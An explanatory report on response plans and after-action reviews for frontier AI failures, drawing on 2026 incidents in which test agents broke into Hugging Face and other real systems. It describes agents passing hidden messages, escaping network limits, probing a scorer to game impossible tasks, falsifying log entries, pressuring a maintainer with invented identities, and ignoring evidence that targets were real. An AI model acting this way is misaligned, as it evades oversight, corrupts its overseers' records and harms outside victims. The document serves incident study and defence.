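# Response planning and after-action review for frontier AI failures

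## What are response plans and after-action reviews?

A response plan is a written agreement, made before an emergency, on what triggers a response, who does what, what powers they have and who informs whom. An after-action review is a structured examination, after the emergency, of what people expected, what happened, why, and what must change. Fire services, hospitals and armies have long used both.

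Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that run on them, has had few response plans or after-action reviews. An agent is a model with tools that let it run code, send messages or spend money to complete a task without a person approving each step. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or tests between July and October 2026. In mid-October, three US agencies published the government's first guidance on handling such events.

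### The emergency management cycle

Emergency managers think of disasters as recurring events and draw their work as a cycle, but they divide it into different phases. *The Emergency Management Cycle*, a page for residents by the City of Laurel, Maryland, lists four: mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. *What is emergency management*, from Jefferson County, Wisconsin, lists prevention as a separate phase. FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, treats preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, training, exercising, evaluating and correcting. The choice of phases makes little difference, and five stages are enough to follow an emergency from start to finish: prevention, preparedness, response, recovery and learning.

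Prevention means finding and removing hazards, while preparedness means getting ready for the times when prevention fails. University at Albany's *What Are the Phases of Emergency Management?* illustrates the difference with everyday examples. Raising a house on stilts in a flood zone limits the damage whether or not anyone is home, whereas preparedness involves assembling the tools and people needed when a flood comes. Response is the urgent work of saving lives and stopping the harm from spreading, and recovery is the slower return to normal service.

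The response plan is part of preparedness, when people write and rehearse it, and it then guides the response and much of the recovery. The after-action review is part of learning and produces a list of changes to prevention and to the plan. Without this step, a company can keep responding to the same failure. Disaster agencies seldom treat learning as a separate phase, but cybersecurity does. The lifecycle in the standard American cybersecurity guide runs from preparation through detection and containment to "post-incident activity", according to a workshop abstract by Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

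### Policy, report, plan and review

Suppose a storage tank catches fire at a chemical plant. The plant has a safety policy that limits how much solvent the tank may hold and requires a working sprinkler above it, but the policy has failed to stop the fire. The manager phones the regulator within the hour, as the law requires. This call is incident reporting, and it does not put out the fire.

The night shift then follows the response plan, which the plant and the town agreed on months ago. Once the gas detector passes a set reading, the operator on duty closes the feed valves without asking anyone. The fire brigade brings foam, and the mayor's office, not the company, tells the neighbours to shut their windows. Six weeks after the fire, investigators meet the operators and firefighters for an after-action review. They find that a valve had been sticking since spring and that one phone number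 in the plan belonged to somebody who had left. The review is useful only if the plant then replaces the valve and corrects the phone list.

AI developers have put most of their written effort into safety policies. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) says the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set clear internal triggers: when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back, and a named body decides. But Mengesha finds that the policies contain no shared understanding of what developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would do if prevention failed. In a crisis, they would therefore hold critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason.

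Reporting is the part that lawmakers most easily mistake for response. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compared the two in slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A report is a formal, one-way notice, usually from a company to an authority, sent within a fixed window after the event to keep regulators informed. Response happens in real time, involves back-and-forth among internal teams and affected parties, and aims to contain and repair the harm. The Forum warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. It has an interest in saying this because its members would have to do the reporting, but the warning is right because reporting a failure does not contain it.

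### How frontier AI can fail

AI incidents can be sorted by the part the AI played. Sean McGregor, in slides for the same workshop, separated accidents and malfunctions from security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, and from misuse, in which somebody intends the harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the workshop report, similarly distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. For someone planning a response, the more useful differences are how fast a failure unfolds, how soon anyone notices it, and how much of it people can undo. Four kinds of failure differ considerably on those measures.

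**Agents acting outside their limits.** Workshop participants warned that these failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They can also be hard to see, because ordinary network monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. According to TechRadar, for example, one model's fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went unnoticed for 72 days. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce the event because the same system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. The developer normally still holds the model and can switch it off. But in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of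 Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) caution that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem.

**Misuse of a released model.** A person uses a model to write malware, say, or to run a fraud, and the misuse often goes unnoticed until the harm surfaces. The developer's options depend almost entirely on how it released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can inspect the requests, close the account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can do none of this to copies already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware with no connection to the developer, retrain it to weaken its safeguards, and pass it on. The developer's corrections reach only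 users who choose to install them. Somani and colleagues raise the same worry about open models, which people can use and modify without oversight. A plan for this case cannot include a recall, so it has to help the targets by patching the software under attack, warning the banks and supporting victims.

**Theft of model weights.** A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer may learn of the theft from a log months later, or never. The stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one, but there may be only one holder at first, so responders who notice in time can stop the transfer partway or find the copy before it spreads. Theft is the closest of these failures to ordinary cybersecurity, although Saul argued that every phase of the usual incident response lifecycle needs rethinking when the target is a model or a training pipeline.

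**A model fault can spread through the services that rely on it.** If an update made a widely used model misread decimal points, every hospital, bank and help desk whose software calls that model would inherit the fault the same day. Staff would see symptoms quickly, but each organisation would see only its own, so the common cause could stay hidden until somebody compared notes. The developer could easily undo the fault by restoring the previous version, if it had kept one, but this would not correct the prescriptions and payments that had already gone out. The US government considered this kind of failure early on. Its AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), called for planning to minimise the effect of AI failures on critical services and infrastructure.

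Where to spend money also depends on how much people can undo. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides loss-of-control events into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. Active response makes sense for the costly ones, with automatic circuit-breakers when the loss of control is accidental and graduated escalation when the AI is an adversary. No response would work for the impossible ones, so he would spend beforehand on resilience to give an AI less to attack. During an event, responders may not know which kind they face. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems but then fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how serious the event is.

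### Control incidents and near misses

American official documents on this subject have largely stopped using the word AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. Under the full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, SI means whatever existing law defines as artificial intelligence, older documents can stay as they are, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that researchers already use the word for AI that surpasses humans at every task. An "SI control incident" in a US document is therefore an AI control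 incident, and the agent involved need not be superhuman at anything.

The phrase comes from the October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NSA is the US signals intelligence agency and CISA the civilian cybersecurity agency, and together with NIST they set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They also define two terms:

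- A control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the scope of the task or ensures human oversight. Those policies may be explicit or implicit. The actions may occur in development, evaluation or use, and they count even if nobody outside the company suffers.
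- A near miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In the first definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides text in a web page telling an agent to send him files, and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

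The agencies also explain that in a cybersecurity incident the target is a system or its information, while in a control incident the source is an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But an agent that moves money without authorization, or operates physical machinery in ways its operator never allowed, may cause a control incident without a cyberattack. A smaller difference is that the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident already includes imminent threats, whereas the agencies classify close calls with agents separately, which makes them easier to count and study.

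The lawyer Frances Green, writing in National Law Review, expects the definitions to be used in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. They will probably be more useful to reviewers than to responders, because investigators often learn late whether an attacker steered the agent, and the company whose systems the agent has entered needs help either way. In the TechRadar article, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot for victims. He sells security to such victims, but his objection is valid. The definition is also narrower than the range of failures above, since theft of weights is a cybersecurity incident, deliberate misuse is instructed, and a wrong answer from a faulty model does not necessarily breach any control. MeriTalk reported that NIST is considering a separate part of its main response guide for misuse and malfunction.

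### The two questions in dispute

Should governments and developers agree on plans before a serious failure, and should a review follow every serious failure by rule?

Mengesha bases his case for agreeing beforehand partly on experiments in which players must jointly pay to avert a climate catastrophe. Contributions collapse when nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe lies, even among players who want to cooperate. He attributes this to doubt about what the others will do, and he thinks filing "if-then" plans with a public authority would reduce that doubt. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a less demanding arrangement in which companies define in advance which events count as incidents, promptly notify an agency that can help contain the damage, and improve their defences afterwards. Mengesha acknowledges that fixed triggers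 have drawbacks. They take work to write, leave managers less room to decide, and lose credibility if they fire on false alarms. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. That could be a reason to agree on one now, or a sign that nobody yet knows enough to choose it well.

The October guidance includes an after-action report among the steps of recovery, but no rule requires developers to write one. Green advises companies to run investigations and after-action reports under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of court. This is sensible advice for a company that expects lawsuits, but it also means that the people who could learn most from the report, such as rival developers with the same weakness, may never read it. Requiring reviews could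 get the findings released, unless companies responded by writing less down.

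## How were the AI incidents of 2026 handled and reviewed?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. This is the best documented of the year's control incidents because Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team each published an account. Anthropic, Meta and Google also had breaches during tests, and agents were also found in government systems. Most of these events went unnoticed for weeks or months. The Hugging Face case is in some ways worse because OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue.

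### The warnings before the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment, without the safeguards it puts on released models, to measure the most the models could do. In its technical report, published on August 26, OpenAI traced the trouble to the spring, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. By May 26 some had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

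A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and told JFrog, the software company that makes the store. It restarted the cyber tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

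Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also wrote that in early July the message board, and the significance of agents talking to each other, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". By then, the on-call staff who responded on June 27 had known about the message board for more than a week, but the information had not reached those leaders.

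### From break-in to disclosure

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that when the company's responders tried to analyse the logs with AI models, they were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish incident responders from attackers. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 events. They ran it on their own hardware, so the logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders.

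On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity on its internal systems. The staff who investigated had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's hostname in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

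Containment took longer than attribution. The July 19 alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI blocked the test completely on July 20. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models behind most of the attack, and OpenAI locked away the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Shutting down a model requires knowing where all its copies are, and the earlier sweep had missed a checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, which OpenAI shut down on July 29.

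### The breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing test transcripts on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all cyber tests that day. By Friday they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during the exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April.

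On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three victims. Neither victim had noticed anything. Anthropic still had not reached the third when it published its account of the incidents on July 30. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's own security systems removed the package after about an hour.

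In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, staff found a set that the original search had skipped. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. By then the company had widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It had also notified everyone affected.

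Meta and Google also had test breaches linked to Irregular, and the companies' disclosures came weeks apart. Part of the reason is that Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic, so it had no findings from Anthropic to pass to its other clients before July 27. In its July 30 post, Anthropic urges other developers to search their own records but gives no date on which anyone warned Irregular's clients directly. A contractor that tests models for several developers could spread such a warning within a day if its contracts required it.

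A separate incident happened in July during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In this case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a software-sharing site, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4.

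### Government systems

On June 18, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened. Parliament held a hearing on October 6. Separately, Anthropic's agents left 20 incomplete applications for US visas.

In the Medicare case, the government was the victim. In the other cases, it is hard to tell when any government heard from a developer. OpenAI describes its first response to the Hugging Face attack in some detail and mentions lawyers, security consultants, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no government agency. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack to law enforcement. Whether developers were legally required to tell a government is a separate question.

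### Which delays could a plan have shortened?

The table counts elapsed time from the start of each event.

| Case | Event | Detected | Traced to a developer's model | Victim told by developer | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | By July 13, by the victim (2 days) | July 20 (9 days) | July 20 (9 days) | By July 16, by the victim (5 days) | July 16 by the victim (5 days); July 21 by OpenAI (10 days) |
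| Three test breaches (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 (about 3 months) | July 24 | July 27, two of three victims | No date given | July 30 |
| Fourth test breach (Anthropic) | January | August (about 7 months) | August | By September 9 | No date given | September 9 (7 to 8 months) |
| GitHub project (AISI test of an Anthropic model) | July | By August 4 | By August 4 | No date given | A government body ran the test | August 4 |
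| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August (44 to 74 days) | August | September 10 (84 days) | September 10 (84 days) | Hearing on October 6 (110 days) |

Most of the lost time passed before the developer knew anything had happened. The remedy is monitoring, because a response plan can't start until someone notices the event. The fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police is another example of this problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, and only afterwards.

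Earlier warnings between companies might also have helped. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found its breaches a day later. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. If OpenAI had told other developers then, Anthropic might have searched eight weeks sooner, possibly before the breach that Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, dates to June in a letter to the company.

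A plan would have mattered most on June 27, two weeks before the attack, when responders knew that agents were using the package store to pass messages and move through the network. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to stop a test after this kind of contact, the on-call staff would not have had to make a judgement. Agents pooling what they learn and moving through a network is a clear warning sign, although the right alarm is easy to pick out in hindsight and a rule that stopped every odd run would be expensive and soon ignored. A plan could also have sent someone more senior the decision to restart on July 7, two days after responders had found an administrator-level compromise.

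The four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's attribution also look avoidable, at least in part. Hugging Face had evidence identifying OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI spoke to Hugging Face by phone on July 17 to ask about its own data. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by then, a standing channel for exchanging such evidence could have led to the attribution that day. If Hugging Face had arranged access to a capable model in advance, its responders would not have had to search for one whose safeguards let them work, though nobody has said how many hours that search took.

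Some delays lasted hours. On July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first attempts to stop the runs. The serious steps on OpenAI's timeline for that day, including the theft of credentials and the takeover of a host machine, happened between 14:43 and 17:00. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. If staff had followed this rule after the first alarm, they would have stopped the runs by about 12:35.

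Anthropic found its breaches on a Friday and told the victims the following Monday, except for one it could not reach. Even a weekend's delay was a risk, because one of the agents had taken working credentials and a few hundred rows of production data, and an owner who knows that can change the passwords the same night. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for between ten and forty days before it told the Australian government. An agreed deadline and a named contact in Canberra would have prevented nearly all of that delay.

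### The reviews of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI wrote the first full review itself. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had retained to assist its lawyers, checked key findings. OpenAI had all the evidence and decided what to publish, but the review was detailed, with 38 pages and a timeline down to the minute.

The review identifies a combination of causes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their tasks kept probing, and the longer they ran, the more likely they were to find the board. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that produced the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

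The changes made afterwards mostly concern control of the environment: tighter network limits, stronger isolation, and automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The closest to a response plan is a new protocol for misbehaving models. It will define which behaviours require escalation, at what severity, which teams must take part, and who may decide to pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. The most severe alarms now page staff at any hour. Much of the rest is still planned, including a tool to end a test automatically when the person paged does not answer.

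OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but the company tested the monitor on an attack it had already studied. On June 27, people received an alarm, looked into it and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is therefore a more important change than the monitor.

The review's largest gap is OpenAI's own handling of such incidents. The company deliberately limited the review to technical lessons and is still examining its handling separately. The review records that on-call staff let the June run continue, but it omits what someone writing a response plan would most want to know: what staff had been told to do, whom they could have woken, and what they would have lost by stopping the test.

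The outside review came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They published one joint report, also on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out its terms unusually openly:

- OpenAI and the two organisations agreed on July 29 on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13.
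- The three investigators took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.
- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and talked in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for data but not fetch it themselves, and they could not run the research model.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the outline of these terms. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and edits to its emphasis and tone. They reported that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions.

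The agreement excluded the earlier events in training, the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. This scope is much narrower than what METR has called for. The Decoder reported that METR believes a full investigation should trace the behaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would work, which could take weeks or months.

Despite those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. The original plan was for two days on site, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and on the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues say the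 extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

The two reviews disagree about why the agents went to Hugging Face, which affects what developers should fix. OpenAI says the agents went there to steal the solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July when Hugging Face published its technical post-mortem. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the automatic scorer, so that they could fool it into passing tasks they knew were impossible. Keeping answers out of reach would address the problem OpenAI describes, but if METR and Redwood are right, it will not help much while the test still contains impossible tasks. METR and Redwood base their explanation on an extensive reading of the agents' messages and reasoning, and it better explains why agents kept going after they had worked out how to produce the answer codes.

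A second discrepancy concerns the evidence itself. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they received, all of them small tests. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, investigators can no longer assume that the log is accurate after a control incident.

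Another weakness was that the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, because there was far too much material for them to read. The same model had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

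### Anthropic's reviews

Anthropic reviewed the three breaches itself, in stages, and its explanation changed. On July 30 it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. It argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had acted accordingly. On August 31 it published an interim account, which it had written and edited alone. There it added two faults in the models themselves: they had bent their reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

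For the September 9 assessment, Anthropic's researchers also reran the models from points within the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and examined their internal activity. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model said. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident for a similar reason, since it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

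This is the best evidence from 2026 for reviewing an incident twice. A company that said nothing until September would have left victims exposed for six weeks, but ending the review in July would have fixed only the network settings.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. In a letter dated September 2, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of his earlier questions. He had asked how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and what rules determined when staff had to escalate an incident or report it to victims and the government. In the September letter, he also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, the company disclosed a fourth and released the full Mythos 5 transcript.

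Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI, where it had six days and was limited to a fixed window of dates.

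In October Anthropic extended outside review beyond single incidents. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that METR researchers would be able to use the company's internal systems much as its staff do. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but said six people cannot audit a whole developer. He has a point about routine oversight, but in an incident review, six people who already know the systems would start well ahead of three newcomers. A wider problem is how independent reviewers can be of a company that grants them access.

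The review of the GitHub incident differed because a government body had run the test and held the evidence. AISI and Anthropic published their findings on October 23. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Kumari reports that when Anthropic reran the test from one point in the transcript, the model started the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI also saw other models carry out similar attacks in simulated tests, so a response plan that treated the incident as a fault in one company's product would miss part of the problem.

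### The training pauses

Both companies paused some training while they made repairs. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks in August and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic described a narrower pause, which covered only its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards).

Some conditions for restarting were more precise than others. OpenAI said it would clear the affected models separately for each workload, subject to monitoring, review, and limits on the environment, network and prompts. It did not say what result would be good enough. According to Casar, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

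Anthropic was more specific. It restarted internal cyber tests after it had installed a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen, searched recent transcripts for earlier attempts, and moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. Before an outside partner begins a test, Anthropic now requires it to have the model try to break out under close supervision and to confirm that the task can be solved. During the test, a monitor must alert a human and end any run that leaves its permitted scope. By August 31, most of the training had also resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for a better version of the blocking system.

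The most obvious condition missing from OpenAI's July 7 restart was the supervised break-out attempt. OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, but agents got out through another one within a day. Relying only on repairs to the last failure means assuming that investigators have found every weakness, which is rarely true after two days.

Anthropic had set a firmer rule during an earlier stoppage. In April, before any of these incidents had come to light, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent, and no repaired environment could return to training until reviewers had certified it again.

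During the August pauses, each company judged for itself whether it had met its own conditions. Casar asked Anthropic whether it would hold back comparable training until METR had finished its review. Most of the training had resumed before Anthropic announced that it had signed the agreement with METR.

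## What should a response plan for a frontier AI failure contain?

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test after an alarm. A response plan lets developers make such decisions in advance, when they are calmer. It needs scenarios, triggers, a severity scale, people with the authority to act, rules for keeping evidence and telling others, and conditions for restarting.

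### The existing frameworks

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026 follow an incident through five stages.

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organizational and personnel response readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
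| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The agencies' technical advice is to give each agent only the access its task requires, monitor it closely, and assume it will often find and exploit mistakes in its environment. Their organisational advice is closer to a response plan. They recommend that a developer score incidents by severity, run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and have independent auditors assess its controls, monitoring and detection. As The Vanguard USA reported, the agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a training run, test or deployment starts or resumes.

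Most of this is established security practice gathered into one checklist. The Russian news report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) points out that the agencies don't prioritize any stage, so a small developer still has to work out what to do first. The incidents of 2026 suggest starting with a reliable way to stop agents and a person authorized to use it.

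The agencies leave some hard questions to future work, including how to score severity and how to test controls with AI attackers when a mistake could harm critical systems. NIST also plans to examine how developers should log what their systems do, according to MeriTalk.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had earlier proposed a framework for models already in public use. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, describes its four stages:

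- **Prepare.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, and writes a playbook of roles and communication channels.
- **Monitor and analyse.** Staff watch how people use the model and sort alarms by impact and urgency.
- **Execute.** They contain the incident, address its cause and switch to a backup service if they have one.
- **Recover and follow up.** They repair the model, test it again and record the lessons.

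IAPS also proposed containment tools that let a developer block particular users, limit how often anyone may query the model, switch off a feature, bar a type of use, or withdraw the model. These tools suit a model that customers are misusing. The ten practices are more useful during a training run, when there is no customer to block and the developer has to stop the agents themselves.

Neither framework settles what governments should do. In their RAND report on loss of control, Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no agreed warning signs. Detection depended mostly on developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments protect whistleblowers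 and that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures. Without an agreed definition and criteria, a developer could follow all ten practices and still not know whether officials would treat an event as an emergency.

China divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares this framework with developers' safety policies and finds that the policies closely match the prevention and warning phases. Developers would need more than these policies for response and recovery.

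### Finding scenarios

Developers mostly identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried a more systematic method. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a technique that engineers use in aviation, rail and car-making. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when every part works. Mylius applied it to a hypothetical agent doing research inside an AI company, in four steps:

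1. **List the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome the company cannot accept, such as the theft of its research. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, such as the agent sending sensitive data outside.
2. **Map the control structure.** The map shows who or what can give orders, to whom, and what information comes back. In this company it includes the users, the automatic monitors, a human auditor and the team in charge of safeguards.
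3. **Find the unsafe orders.** For every order, the analyst asks what happens if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time, and if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. **Work back to the causes.** The analyst asks what could lead a person or a program to make each of these errors.

For example, a plan should cover four ways an order to shut down the agent can go wrong. The team might not give the order while data is leaking, might give it when nothing has leaked, might give it too late, or might keep the agent off long after fixing the problem. The last is easy to overlook because people who fear a rogue agent seldom think about the harm of leaving a useful system off.

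The fourth step turns these cases into instructions. A shutdown might come late because the monitor alerted people who were asleep, because the engineer on duty thought she needed a manager's approval, or because a copy of the agent was running somewhere else. The plan therefore needs an on-call rota, advance authority for the engineer on duty to stop the agent, and an up-to-date list of the agent's copies. OpenAI lacked a complete list in July 2026, when its shutdown missed a saved version of the research model.

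Mylius also considered an agent that hides notes in the company's file storage so that they survive a memory wipe. He published this in September 2025, and the following spring OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in an internal package store. This near match shows that STPA can produce realistic scenarios, though it does not prove that STPA beats a good workshop. The method also need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Such estimates tend to overstate the method's benefit because the engineers already know what went wrong.

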